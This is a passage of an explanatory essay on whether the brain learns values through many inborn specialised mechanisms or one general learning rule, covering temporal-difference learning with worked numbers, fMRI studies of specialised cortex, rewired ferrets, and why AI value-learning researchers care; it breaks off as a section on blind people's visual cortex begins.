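# Specialised brain regions or one general learning algorithm: how brains learn values

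## The question and the parts of a learning brain

*Value learning* is the process by which people come, through experience, to treat things such as food, warmth, friends, fairness and a good reputation as good or bad. Psychologists and neuroscientists have argued for decades about how the brain does this. Some hold that it has many inborn mechanisms, each for one kind of problem, such as choosing food or keeping allies. Others think that one general learning procedure, applied to whatever a person encounters, could be enough. The evidence includes brain scans, studies of brain damage and recordings from single cells in animals. AI researchers are also interested, because some of them want machines to acquire human values.

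In September, a six-year-old girl doesn't care what her new friend at school thinks of her drawings. By spring, she cares so much that a frown from the friend can spoil her afternoon, and she will redo a drawing to get praise.

One simple answer is that children are born ready to care about approval. On this view, natural selection favoured ancestors who kept their allies, so every child inherits a mechanism that marks approval as good and learns from experience only whose approval counts. *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas* (Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett, 2005) lists social approval among the things that a human brain must rank above their opposites from the start, just as it must rank sweet tastes above putrid ones.

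The other simple answer is that the friend's approval kept coming with things the girl already liked: snacks, games and company at lunch. After enough pairings, she came to like the approval too. This account requires no mechanism specific to approval, and the same process would have worked for a doorbell or a brand of biscuit. Cosmides and Tooby (2013), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, describe and reject this view, in which evolution supplies a few basic rewards, such as food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain, and a learning process with no particular content produces all other values.

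Neither answer is quite satisfactory as it stands, partly because each of them runs several claims together.

### Place, origin and rule

Someone who asks whether the brain has a special mechanism for valuing friends may be asking where in the brain the valuing happens, whether the mechanism is inborn, or what its learning rule is (the procedure by which experience changes what the brain stores). These are separate questions, and much of the argument in this field comes from mistaking an answer to one for an answer to another.

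Suppose a scanner shows a patch of the girl's brain that is active only when she thinks about her friend's opinion. Neuroscientists call this functional specialisation. Knowing where the patch is doesn't tell us whether its specialisation is inborn, because practice can also produce a specialised mechanism. Tooby and colleagues, who believe in a great many inborn mechanisms, acknowledge in a footnote that driving may run as a sealed-off routine in an experienced driver even though it is not innate.

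To find out where a specialisation comes from, an experimenter needs a comparison that separates the effects of inheritance from those of practice. Cosmides and Tooby describe one from work by New and colleagues on attention. Volunteers watched two nearly identical photographs alternate rapidly and tried to spot the difference. People often miss even large changes in this task, such as a building disappearing, but the volunteers caught changes to animals faster and more accurately than changes to plants, tools, buildings or vehicles. City people have years of practice at watching cars, and their lives depend on it, while animals such as pigeons matter little to them. If practice alone had shaped their attention, they should have spotted changes to vehicles at least as well as changes to animals.

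That is decent evidence that something inborn tilts human attention towards animals, but it doesn't show what that something is, and it concerns attention rather than value. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), one of a series of essays on the safety of brain-like AI, the researcher Steven Byrnes points to signs that the human brainstem forces newborns to attend to faces. A similar crude, inborn detector for animals would also fit the photograph results, because it would often direct attention to animals and a general learner would then become good at recognising them.

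A behaviour that seems inborn can still be learned. In a companion essay, *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised 2026), Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but has no instructions for singing one. The bird could learn to sing by trial and error. Any naturalist would call the song inborn, even though every bird of the species had learned it.

A single learning rule can serve many brain regions. Different areas of the adult cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, handle vision, hearing, movement, language and planning. Byrnes favours the hypothesis that all these areas run a more or less similar algorithm and have different skills because they receive different inputs and training signals. He compares the cortex to the transformer, a single design of artificial neural network that engineers have trained to produce text, images, music or robot movements.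 He concedes that cortical areas differ in their number of cell layers, cell shapes and wiring, and that opinions differ on how much this matters, but he regards these differences as settings of one algorithm. If he is right, a single general rule would produce specialised areas, so their existence alone is not evidence against such a rule.

Even specialists confuse these distinctions. The philosopher Jerry Fodor wrote that a perfectly general learning mechanism could start life with a lot of knowledge. Tooby and colleagues called this baffling. They argued that a learner that starts out expecting two sexes, or a mother, will do better in worlds where those expectations hold, so it is not general. Both sides have a point, because Fodor means the learning rule, which can be the same for every subject, while his critics are judging the whole system, including the knowledge it starts with. Pietraszewski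 and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, argue that the entire forty-year dispute over mental modules rests on a confusion about the level at which people are describing the mind.

### A general rule, worked in numbers

The best-known candidate for a general rule comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error from rewards. The opening chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, *Introduction* (2018), distinguishes reward from value. *Reward* is a number measuring how good or bad the present moment is for the learner. *Value* is the total reward the learner can expect from now on. A cold walk to a friend's house brings little reward but has a high value if a good afternoon usually follows. Sutton and Barto write that "without rewards there could be no values," but the learner's choices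 depend on the values.

The learner's problem is to get the forecasts right. In the chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* (2018) Sutton and Barto give a rule that does so one step at a time. Each time the learner moves from one situation to the next, it computes a prediction error:

error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that arrives on the way from the present situation to the next one. V(now) is the learner's current estimate of the value of the present situation, and V(next) is its estimate for the situation that follows. The Greek letter γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future reward counts compared with immediate reward; at 1 the two count equally. The learner then corrects its old estimate by a fraction of the error:

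new V(now) = old V(now) + α × error

The fraction α (alpha) is the learning rate. If α is 1, the learner replaces its old estimate with the latest evidence, and if α is 0.1, it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards that evidence. The end point of an episode has a value of 0 by definition, because no reward can follow it.

Suppose the girl's friend smiles, then a shared sweet worth 10 units of reward follows and the episode ends. The smile starts with a value of 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. The first time, the error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, and half of that raises the smile's value to 5. The second time, the girl partly expects the sweet, so the error is only 10 + 0 − 5 = 5.

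| Occasion | Value of the smile before | Reward | Error | Value of the smile after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Second | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Third | 7.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 8.75 |

The value keeps rising slowly towards 10 and the error shrinks towards 0, so there is nothing more to learn from the sweet once it is fully expected.

The term γV(next) lets value spread backwards in time. Suppose the girl hears the friend's footsteps before she sees the smile, and γ is 1. No reward arrives between footsteps and smile. On the first occasion the smile has no value yet, so the footsteps gain none. On the second the smile is worth 5, so the error when it appears is 0 + 5 − 0 = 5, and the value of the footsteps rises to 2.5. On the third it reaches 5. The footsteps have gained value even though the sweet never directly followed them. Sutton and Barto illustrate the same mechanism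 with a commuter who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute drive. The commuter reaches the car 5 minutes later, sees rain, and now expects 35 minutes more. The error is 5 + 35 − 30 = 10 minutes, and the commuter can correct the first forecast without waiting to get home.

The rule is domain-general in the sense that neither formula has a term specific to sweets, friends or traffic. It also has some biological support. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* explains that brief bursts of activity in the brain's dopamine neurons behave much like this error.

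The next example keeps the same rule and changes only the *reward function*, meaning whatever determines how much reward each outcome produces. Byrnes suggests comparing a human whose brainstem rewards high social status with a squirrel whose brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn, though he adds that this oversimplifies. In this example, each animal wins a companion's approval three times and buries a nut three times, again with a learning rate of 0.5 and starting values of 0.

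| | Reward for approval | Value of approval after three occasions | Reward for burying a nut | Value of burying after three occasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like reward function | 10 | 8.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Squirrel-like reward function | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8.75 |

The same arithmetic can lead animals to want different things. If company carried a reward of −10 for a solitary species, its members would learn to value company at −8.75 and avoid it. So finding that two creatures have different values, or that one has unusual values, is not evidence that they learn by different rules. Proof that all learning in the brain follows a single rule would also not settle how much evolution had built into the rewards.

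The girl's case shows why the contents of the reward function matter. If the sweets stop, the next smile brings an error of 0 − 8.75, which cuts the smile's value to about 4.4, and the one after that cuts it to about 2.2. Under this simple rule, the smile has value only because it predicts sweets. Yet most children keep wanting a friend's approval long after the snacks stop. Approval may itself be an input to the reward function, as the first simple answer holds, or it may keep predicting other good things, such as company. Or learning may turn a prediction into something wanted for its own sake, an acquired incentive, in a way that these formulas leave out.

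The formulas also require a learner that can already tell one situation from another. Sutton and Barto say that their book mostly leaves aside how a learner constructs its description of the situation. This hardly matters for a tone followed by juice, but "my friend thinks well of my drawing" is a different kind of thing to detect, and a brain could have inborn help with detecting it as well as with the reward.

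### Who holds what

Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and many other evolutionary psychologists defend evolved modularity, the view that the mind contains a large number of inborn mechanisms specialised by content. Each mechanism was shaped by a problem that ancestral hunter-gatherers faced, such as avoiding predators, choosing mates or detecting cheats. *Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science* quotes their image of "a confederation of hundreds or thousands of functionally dedicated computers" and the psychologist Steven Pinker's comparison of the mind to a Swiss army knife. Their claim is less extreme than these images suggest, because Tooby and colleagues accept that some mental operations work on any content and say only that there are many more evolved specialisations than scientists have traditionally believed.

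Tooby and colleagues have a philosophical argument and an engineering argument. The philosophical one starts from David Hume's observation that no "ought" follows from an "is". The same human baby is an object of care to its mother, a meal to a predator and a home to a parasite. The facts about the baby are the same for all three, so its value cannot be one of those facts, and no amount of sensing and pattern-finding will reveal it. They conclude that every animal needs an inborn core of valuations to get started, and that the real dispute is over "how large the core set must be".

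This seems right, and it fits the formulas, in which every value stays at 0 without r. But a reward function satisfies the argument, so Hume gives no reason to expect more than one learning rule.

The engineering argument is that different problems need different standards of success. Tooby and colleagues illustrate it with a program that picks food for its kindness and friends for their flavour and calories. The example reasonably supports having several kinds of reward, but it is weaker evidence against a single learning rule, because one reward function can contain a term for taste and another for kindness. Cosmides and Tooby make a stronger argument about learning itself. They argue that machinery good at learning which local animals are dangerous, and whether to freeze, run or climb a tree, lacks the properties it would need to acquire a grammar, and vice versa. A learner would also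 never finish if it had to consider every conceivable action in every situation. These last two points do bear on the learning rule, or at least on what a general rule would need to have built in.

Jacob Cannell, who writes on AI and neuroscience, defends the opposite view, that the brain is a universal learning machine. According to Cannell, the genome provides the learning machinery, a reward system, a rough initial wiring plan and a small library of simple circuits, and all the significant procedures of the adult mind are learned. Cannell's reasons include the genome's limited room for instructions and the fact that large areas of cortex look like repeated copies of a simple pattern. Cannell allows that the reward machinery is somewhat complicated, so the universal learner has an inborn core too. Cannell and the evolutionary psychologists disagree about how large that core is and whether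 anything outside it is inborn.

Byrnes thinks the brain combines a general learner with elaborate inborn rewards. He agrees with evolutionary psychologists that human nature includes many specific drives, including those behind love, guilt, status-seeking and the sense of fairness. He disagrees with them about where in the brain these drives sit, and he thinks evolutionary psychology as now practised has the wrong framework. He holds that most of the brain *learns from scratch*, meaning that its outputs are useless to the animal early in life and improve only through experience. He distinguishes this from a blank slate, because a part that learns from scratch still has an inborn learning rule, wiring plan and settings such as its learning rate. Even a cortex with 50,000 different learning rules in 50,000 places would count as learning from scratch, though he does not believe there are so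 many.

### The parts of the brain

Byrnes calls the parts of the brain that learn from scratch the *learning subsystem*. He estimates that they make up more than nine-tenths of the human brain's volume, with the cortex and striatum accounting for about 80 per cent and the cerebellum for about 10. The striatum lies beneath the cortex, receives signals from it, and helps to select actions and learn from reward. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, is best known for coordinating movement. The hippocampus stores memories of events, and it illustrates learning from scratch well because the ability to recall is useless until there is something to remember. The amygdala, a small cluster deep in the temporal lobe, is heavily involved in learning what to fear and what to want. Within the cortex, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low in the middle of the frontal lobes, is especially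 important for questions of value. It becomes active when people judge how much something is worth to them.

Byrnes calls the rest of the brain, chiefly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, the *steering subsystem*. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and sexual behaviour. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing and many reflexes. Most dopamine neurons are in its upper part, the midbrain. These regions work from birth. They can act alone, as when a mouse sees a dark shape growing overhead and runs because a brainstem circuit links a bird detector to escape. They also send the learning subsystem its rewards and other training signals, which is what Byrnes means by steering. Experience can change the steering subsystem too, but in small, specific ways. For example, one connection in a rodent's brain, which Byrnes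 compares to a counter, grows stronger with each fight the animal wins and makes the animal more aggressive.

Byrnes rejects the similar-sounding popular story of a "lizard brain" with a newer, thinking brain on top, because the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of both subsystems. He insists that each subsystem needs its own sensory processing. The visual cortex, for example, learns its own patterns, so the genome cannot specify in advance which of its neurons will come to represent a growing dark shape, and therefore cannot connect those neurons to running away. The superior colliculus, a visual structure in the brainstem, can have a detector for that shape from the start.

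The same reasoning makes the case of the girl and her friend harder to explain. An *innate drive*, as Byrnes uses the term, is a part of the reward function in the steering subsystem. The learning subsystem acquires and holds concepts such as debt, grades and popularity, and nothing in the hypothalamus represents popularity. If evolution has made approval rewarding, some signal that the brainstem or hypothalamus can detect must connect the drive to the concept. Byrnes's account depends largely on whether he can explain that connection. He is unsure how far his colleagues agree with him. Randall O'Reilly, who builds computer models of the brain, has endorsed the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, but Byrnes expects that Cosmides, Tooby and Pinker would strongly disagree.

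### Why AI researchers ask

In AI research, "value learning" also means a machine learning what people value. The two meanings are related because a machine built to infer human values needs some description of what to look for.

In *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016), Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay imagine a household robot that cooks the family pet because it correctly infers the animal's nutritional value but not what the animal means to the family. Writing out every human value in advance seems hopeless to them, so they favour systems that start with an uncertain guess about our values and refine it by watching our behaviour. With a better first guess, the machine needs fewer observations to get our values right and makes fewer harmful mistakes while learning.

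For that first guess, Sarma and Hay propose informally splitting human values into three ingredients: mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. The mammalian part comes from Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who describe seven emotional systems common to mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. These systems depend heavily on regions below the cortex. Much of what people call their values would then come from thinking and history acting on a fairly small inherited base, so the machine's first guess could be simple too. Sarma and Hay hope that some conflicts between cultures would turn out to be shallow, like an argument between two friends over Indian or Italian food when one wants spice, the other wants noodles, and Thai food would suit both. This is an easy example, and they do not show that real moral conflicts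 have the same structure.

Two years later, Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018) proposed a different split in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*. Its three parts are reward systems that all mammals share, reward systems with specifically human elaborations (such as family membership, group affiliation, storytelling and gift-giving), and the products of human deliberation and culture. In the earlier version, the six-year-old's wish for praise would be mammalian attachment plus a clever human mind, whereas in the later one humans may have a reward of their own for belonging to a group. Sarma and colleagues call their split one possible decomposition among others and do not test it against the earlier one.

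Byrnes's more worrying reason for asking is that engineers could copy the brain's learning subsystem and attach rewards unlike those of any animal, just as the same learning algorithm can master chess or Go depending on the reward it receives. He expects this to happen by default. Human social instincts would be missing unless someone worked out how they operate and persuaded developers to include them. Writing a better reward is also hard, because a goal such as curing Alzheimer's disease is a concept that the machine has to learn first. The concept will be somewhere in a huge unlabelled structure, so the programmer cannot simply point to it.

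All of these plans depend on reliable facts about human motivation. Between their two proposals, Sarma, Hay and Safron called for an organised effort to identify and replicate the key findings on human values, in *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017). Large replication projects had found low rates of success in several sciences. Because repeating every experiment would be wasteful, they wanted to begin with "linchpin" results, those on which confidence in a whole body of work depends. They also wanted experts to work through controversies that no single replication could settle. Their leading candidate was the dispute over how much of human emotion is inborn. Panksepp traces emotions to programs that evolution has conserved across species. Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that people mostly construct emotions through social inference, and that earlier studies of emotion in animals may rest on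 doubtful interpretations and unreliable methods. If Barrett is right, the mammalian ingredient in Sarma and Hay's own scheme is in doubt. By 2018 Sarma and colleagues were calling replication the most immediate next step, and they had opened a public project to collect suggestions for studies worth repeating.

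## Brain scans and how specialised the adult cortex is

The existence of specialised patches in the adult cortex is among the best-replicated findings in human neuroscience. Some patches respond far more to faces than to objects, others to places or written words, and each kind lies in roughly the same position in almost every healthy adult. Researchers still disagree about how sharp the specialisation is and whether labels like "faces" and "places" correctly describe what the patches respond to.

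Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Active brain tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood, which alters the magnetic signal the scanner measures. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes, or voxels, about 2 millimetres across, and records one signal for each. Each voxel of cortex holds more than a hundred thousand neurons.

### Finding a region in one person

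The position of a patch differs from brain to brain. If a researcher aligns scans of twenty brains and averages them, one person's face patch will partly overlap another person's body patch, and the average will look less specialised than any single brain. A *functional localiser* avoids this by finding the region separately in each person.

To find one volunteer's face region, a researcher scans the volunteer looking at faces for a while, then at objects, then at faces again. Within a broad search area on the underside of the brain, the researcher compares each voxel's response to faces with its response to objects and keeps the tenth of the voxels with the most reliable difference. This selection isn't yet evidence of a face preference, because noise alone would have put some voxels in the top tenth. The researcher therefore measures the same voxels again in held-out data, meaning scans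 that played no part in choosing them, where any preference that was a fluke will disappear.

In *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions*, Marvi, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) combined many such comparisons in a single procedure. Twenty adults watched short videos of faces, scenes, bodies, objects or strings of letters. While watching, they listened to unrelated recordings of stories, made-up words, scrambled speech or sums, and answered questions about what they heard. Every kind of video was paired with every kind of recording, so the researchers could separate the effects of the two.

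The comparison for thinking about other minds uses two kinds of story. In one, Laura leaves for camp without braiding her horse's mane, and William braids it while she is away. The volunteer must work out what Laura expects to find when she comes home. In the other, a traffic camera photographs a black car, and someone later paints the car red. Both stories require the volunteer to keep track of an outdated representation of the world, but only the first involves a person's belief.

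Marvi and colleagues counted a region as found if at least 10 voxels in the search area passed a strict statistical threshold. Three runs of the procedure take 14 minutes.

| Preferred material | Comparison | People with the region after 14 minutes (of 20) | After all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Faces against objects | 20 | 20 |
| Places | Scenes against objects | 18 | 18 |
| Bodies | Bodies against objects | 18 | 18 |
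| Written words | Letter strings against objects | 11 | 14 |
| Language (six areas) | Stories against made-up words | 17 to 20 | 18 to 20 |
| Other people's thoughts | Stories about beliefs against stories about photographs | 8 | 17 |
| Hard tasks | Sums against stories | 19 to 20 | 20 |

The procedure covers 14 regions or groups of regions, including others for faces, places, objects and speech sounds. In held-out data, almost all responded significantly more to their preferred material than to each of the alternatives, and in most the response was about twice as strong. The weakest result in the table is for the region involved in thinking about other people's thoughts, which is the one closest to friendship and reputation. The 14-minute scan located it in only 8 of the 20 volunteers by the strict count, although the longer scan found it in 17, as many as the standard test did.

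The last row of the table describes the *multiple-demand network*, a set of frontal and parietal areas that respond to many kinds of difficult task. It is the best candidate for general-purpose cortex on this map, but it is slightly less general than its name suggests. It responded strongly to the sums but hardly at all to the stories or the speech tasks, even though the volunteers found those at least as hard.

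### Categories or dimensions

A localiser compares a few kinds of material that the researcher chose in advance. In *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*, Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2025) say they think this habit has misled the field, writing that "one cannot infer selectivity from selective sampling." They first plotted a face-selective area's average response to nine face concepts and nine object concepts. Faces produced a much stronger average response, as usual. Then they plotted the area's responses to all 720 concepts in a large collection of pictures. These fell along a smooth curve with no step between faces and everything else, and the top ten included animals and body parts.

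One proposal is that visual cortex is organised around what people need to do, such as dealing with others, finding their way or handling objects. A jogger who meets a woman walking a dog may need to judge her gaze, the tightness of the leash and the wetness of the grass to get past. If the jogger decides to pet the dog instead, the dog's mood matters more and the grass less. The jogger needs information about several categories at once, and which information matters depends on the jogger's goal at that moment.

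Their best example is food. Several teams analysed responses to thousands of photographs and reported patches of visual cortex that respond more strongly to food than to other things. *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* (Ritchie, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) found that foods people can pick up produce responses much like those to tools in location, strength and pattern. At least part of the "food" response may therefore be a response to things people can grasp rather than to nutritional value, so it isn't clear evidence of inborn machinery for valuing food.

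The smooth curve is evidence against the claim that a face area responds only to faces. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the area responds mainly to faces and similar things, and Ritchie and colleagues accept that the standard category effects are robust. The part of their proposal about changing goals has less support so far. The picture collections they draw on each used only one task, so they can't show what happens when the viewer's purpose changes. In the experiment by Marvi and colleagues, the visual regions kept their preferences while the volunteers were busy with the recordings, and five pilot volunteers who watched the videos without recordings showed no clear increase in selectivity. That counts somewhat against a strong dependence on goals, though ignoring a video is quite different from pursuing an everyday activity, such as jogging, when a dog appears. In a later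 reply to commentaries, Ritchie and colleagues agreed that their framework still needs a lot of theoretical and experimental work.

Van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs (2026), in *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, tested whether the two pictures are really rivals. They used scans of four people who had each looked at 10,000 photographs, and broke down the responses in a face area, a body area and a place area into a limited number of dimensions. A dimension is a feature that a photograph can have to a greater or lesser degree. Their method treats each voxel's response as a weighted sum:

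response of a voxel to a photograph ≈ sum over all dimensions of (photograph's score × voxel's weight)

Neither scores nor weights can be negative, so a dimension can raise the predicted response but never lower it. In an invented example, a voxel has a weight of 3 for faces and 1 for animals. A portrait of a woman with her dog scores 2 on faces and 1 on animals, so the predicted response is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. A distant horse scores 0 on faces and 2 on animals, so the predicted response is 2. The voxel responds more strongly to faces, but its response also carries information about animals.

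Van Dyck and colleagues kept only the dimensions that matched across all four people. This left eight in the face area, 20 in the body area and 10 in the place area, and together they accounted for roughly a third of the variation in the responses. The most consistent dimensions in each area concerned its preferred category. The face area also had dimensions for animals, food and text, among others.

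The extra dimensions do not seem to have come only from weakly specialised voxels near the edge of each area. If they had, the voxels with the strongest preference should have depended on the fewest dimensions, but the correlation between the two measures was close to zero in the body and place areas. In the face area it was 0.23, which was not statistically significant, though with only four people a modest effect would be easy to miss.

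Many dimensions formed clusters inside the expected area and also extended well beyond it. So an area can be a real peak on a continuous map without having a sharp boundary. Because each voxel pools so many neurons, fMRI at this resolution can't show whether a voxel that responds to several dimensions contains neurons that each respond to several things or separate groups of neurons with narrow preferences.

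### Arguments against localising functions

A broader objection is to assigning mental functions to places at all. Noble, Curtiss and colleagues (2024) argue in *The tip of the iceberg* that a typical brain area takes part in several kinds of mental activity, and that several systems can support the same activity. For example, people sometimes recover language after losing the tissue that supported it. What an area does also depends on the situation and on the state of the rest of the brain.

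The paper's title refers to a problem with how brain scans are analysed. Researchers usually test each voxel separately and keep only those that pass a strict threshold. If a mental process produces a strong response in one place and a weak response almost everywhere, only the strong response passes. The next study then concentrates on that place, and its results seem to confirm the first map.

Noble and colleagues expect more specialised circuitry for basic sensory processes and for quick reactions, such as fleeing from a bee, than for complex and recently evolved abilities. So they disagree with others less over early vision than over language and thinking about other people, which are closer to most of the things people value.

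Researchers who use localisers reply that much of the apparent overlap comes from averaging different brains. Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *The Extended Language Network*, scanned 772 people as they read sentences and lists of made-up words. Many also memorised the positions of flashing squares. When the researchers measured whole anatomical areas, some frontal areas seemed to handle both language and the memory task, but within any one person the two responses hardly overlapped. In one stretch of the left temporal lobe, the response to sentences exceeded the response to the memory task by 1.39 across the whole area and by 2.80 in the voxels located person by person. *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* reports the same pattern in the lateral prefrontal cortex, where patches for language and for thinking about other minds lie next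 to, but separate from, the patches for demanding tasks.

Wolna and colleagues calculate that language-selective voxels fill about 22 cubic centimetres, or 3.5 per cent of the brain's grey matter. These voxels are widely scattered, and some are in the cerebellum. A horror story also activates the amygdala, but so do frightening things that involve no words, so the researchers don't count that response as language processing.

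This is a good answer to the claim that areas serve many functions, at least where that claim rests on group averages. The iceberg objection still has some force, because the 3.5 per cent includes only voxels that passed a strict threshold. But Wolna and colleagues got a similar volume when they instead took the top tenth of voxels in each area, and selectivity fell steeply beyond that point. Their results do not address recovery after damage, because a map of healthy adults shows which tissue does a job now, and other tissue might have been able to learn it.

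### Networks fitted to brain responses

Localisers can only find preferences that somebody thought to test. Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, tried to avoid this limit by having an artificial neural network learn a region's preferences from scans alone.

The researchers used brain scans from four people who had seen 37,000 photographs between them. They built a separate network, with random initial settings, for each of four regions that earlier work had linked to faces, bodies, words and places. Each network received a photograph and had to predict the response of every voxel in its region. Training adjusted the settings to reduce the squared difference between prediction and measurement. The networks received no labels for what the photographs contained, such as a face or a sign. On new photographs, their predictions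 reached about 65 per cent of the best accuracy that the noise in the scans allows, about as good as those from a network trained on a million labelled images.

Khosla and Wehbe then looked for what each simulated voxel had learned to detect. They ran the networks on a separate collection of pictures in which people had labelled every pixel. For each simulated voxel they marked the parts of a picture that drove its response and measured how well those parts coincided with each labelled concept:

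overlap = pixels in both areas ÷ pixels in at least one of them

If the voxel's response picks out 100 pixels, heads cover 100 pixels and the two areas share 20, the overlap is 20 divided by the 180 pixels they cover together, or about 0.11. Khosla and Wehbe counted anything above 0.04 as a match. In the face network, 2,192 simulated voxels matched "head" best, with a typical overlap of about 0.13. The body network mainly picked out people, the word network signboards and the place network windows.

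They repeated the training for the face and body regions after removing every photograph that contained a person. The new face network had never processed a human face, but 1,935 of its simulated voxels still matched "head" best. The typical overlap fell to about 0.08, so the preference was weaker but easily recognisable. Removing the animals as well made little difference. The researchers then generated images to excite these simulated voxels as much as possible and got concentric circles.

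The likely explanation is that the face region responds a little to many things that share some of a face's structure, such as round shapes with smaller round shapes inside them. From thousands of these faint responses, the network could learn the pattern that the region responds to most strongly, and real faces fit that pattern better than anything else in the pictures. Khosla and Wehbe conclude that the region acts as a *domain-general filter*, meaning that it responds to a visual pattern wherever the pattern occurs.

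Such a filter can also be a specialised region, much like a slot in a coin sorter that is exactly as wide as a particular coin. The slot sorts by width alone, so it occasionally lets a washer through. But in a working shop nearly everything that falls through it is that coin, so the shopkeeper can rely on it. Similarly, the face region is "domain-general" because of the features it responds to, and "specialised" because of what activates it most strongly in ordinary life and what the rest of the brain can use it for. Another of Khosla and Wehbe's tests supports calling it specialised. They used each network's output to identify 20 people from photographs. The face network was right 85 per cent of the time and the other three 79 to 80 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for guessing.

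Khosla and Wehbe take the experiment without people as strong evidence against machinery devoted to faces. That seems too strong if they mean it as a claim about origins. A detector that evolved specifically for faces would also respond faintly to things that resemble faces, and a network trained on those faint responses could reconstruct the detector's preference for faces just as well. Khosla and Wehbe point out that their training signal came from brains with a lifetime's experience of faces. Network models also call for caution more generally. In *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, Dipani and Ratan Murty examined 35 artificial networks and found consistent differences between their category preferences and those of human visual cortex.

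Khosla and Wehbe trained one network on nearly 29,000 voxels from the whole ventral visual cortex, the part of the brain most involved in recognising what things are. They found detectors for heads, signboards, skin and food, plus a few for parts of scenes such as sky and windows. They found none for the thousands of other concepts on their list, including cars, doors and chairs. That is far fewer than the hundreds or thousands of dedicated mechanisms that evolutionary psychologists propose. However, the analysis covers only vision, and it would have missed a mechanism smaller than a voxel or one that works through a pattern spread over many voxels.

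### Origins and value

The written-word region must owe much of its specialisation to learning. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people couldn't read, so natural selection could not realistically have built a region for it. Yet Marvi and colleagues found a word region in 18 of their 20 volunteers using the standard localiser, the same kind of test that finds the face region, so passing that test is not evidence that a region is inborn. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Visual Cognitive Neuroscience* treats the question of whether these regions are innate or acquired as a separate debate. To make progress on it, researchers have to study infants, or people and animals with unusual experience.

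The map also provides very little evidence about value, because none of the comparisons behind the 14 regions varied how much the volunteers wanted or feared anything. Wolna and colleagues found language-selective voxels in the amygdala and the ventromedial frontal cortex, which other research connects with value, but they compared language only with the memory task that used flashing squares. Unlike flashing squares, sentences have meaning, and some are about things people care about. The voxels might therefore be responding to language itself, to meaning, or to how much the content matters to the reader.

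To separate these possibilities, an experimenter would have to keep the content the same and change only how much the person values it. For the six-year-old and her drawings, comparing beliefs with photographs might locate the tissue she uses to work out what her friend thinks. Finding where her brain registers how much that opinion matters to her would require comparing the friend's praise with the same words from a child whose opinion means nothing to her.

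## Altered experience and how the cortex becomes specialised

To find out whether inheritance or experience makes a region of cortex specialised, researchers study subjects whose sensory input was unusual. For example, signals from the eye may have reached a part of the cortex that normally handles sound, or the subject may have seen no faces during infancy.

### Vision in the auditory cortex

Signals from the eyes and ears reach the cortex through separate relay stations in the thalamus, deep in the brain. In newborn ferrets, Mriganka Sur's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology cut the auditory relay off from its usual input. Fibres from the eye then grew into that relay, which passed visual signals on to the primary auditory cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the ears. The surgeons did not operate on the cortex or the fibres that connect the relay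 to it.

Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, looked in these animals for a kind of organisation typical of visual cortex. Most cells in the primary visual cortex respond best to edges at one angle. Neighbouring cells tend to prefer similar angles, and the preferences form a map across the cortical surface. The map contains "pinwheels", points from which patches for all the angles fan out. In two normal ferrets, the auditory cortex gave no measurable response to visual patterns.

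In four rewired ferrets, the auditory cortex had a map of angles, including pinwheels. Its individual cells were as sharply tuned as cells in normal visual cortex and fired at similar rates. The map was cruder, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre compared with 4.5 in normal visual cortex, and its patches were larger and less evenly spaced.

The wiring inside the cortex had changed too. Sharma and colleagues injected a tracer at one spot and counted the patches of cells that sent connections there. They found about 12 patches in normal visual cortex, 4 in normal auditory cortex and 12 in rewired auditory cortex, although the rewired patches were bigger than the visual ones. So the input had altered connections that the surgeons never touched, without making auditory cortex identical to visual cortex.

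To test whether an animal can act on such a map, the same laboratory rewired ferrets on one side of the brain and trained them to respond one way to lights and another way to sounds. When a light appeared in the part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway served, the ferrets responded as though they had seen a light rather than heard a sound. They could also use the rewired pathway to tell wide stripes from narrow ones, though not as finely as with the normal pathway.

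The ferrets were probably not using a remnant of their normal visual system. In a control described by Makin and Krakauer (2023) in *Against cortical reorganisation*, destroying the normal visual relay made no significant difference to one ferret's performance, but destroying the rewired auditory cortex removed most of its ability to detect the light and left its response to sounds intact.

### The visual cortex of people born blind

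More than a third of the primate cortex is associated with vision, and in people born blind this tissue has never received a visual signal. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews what it does instead, and the findings are hard to fit into a single account.

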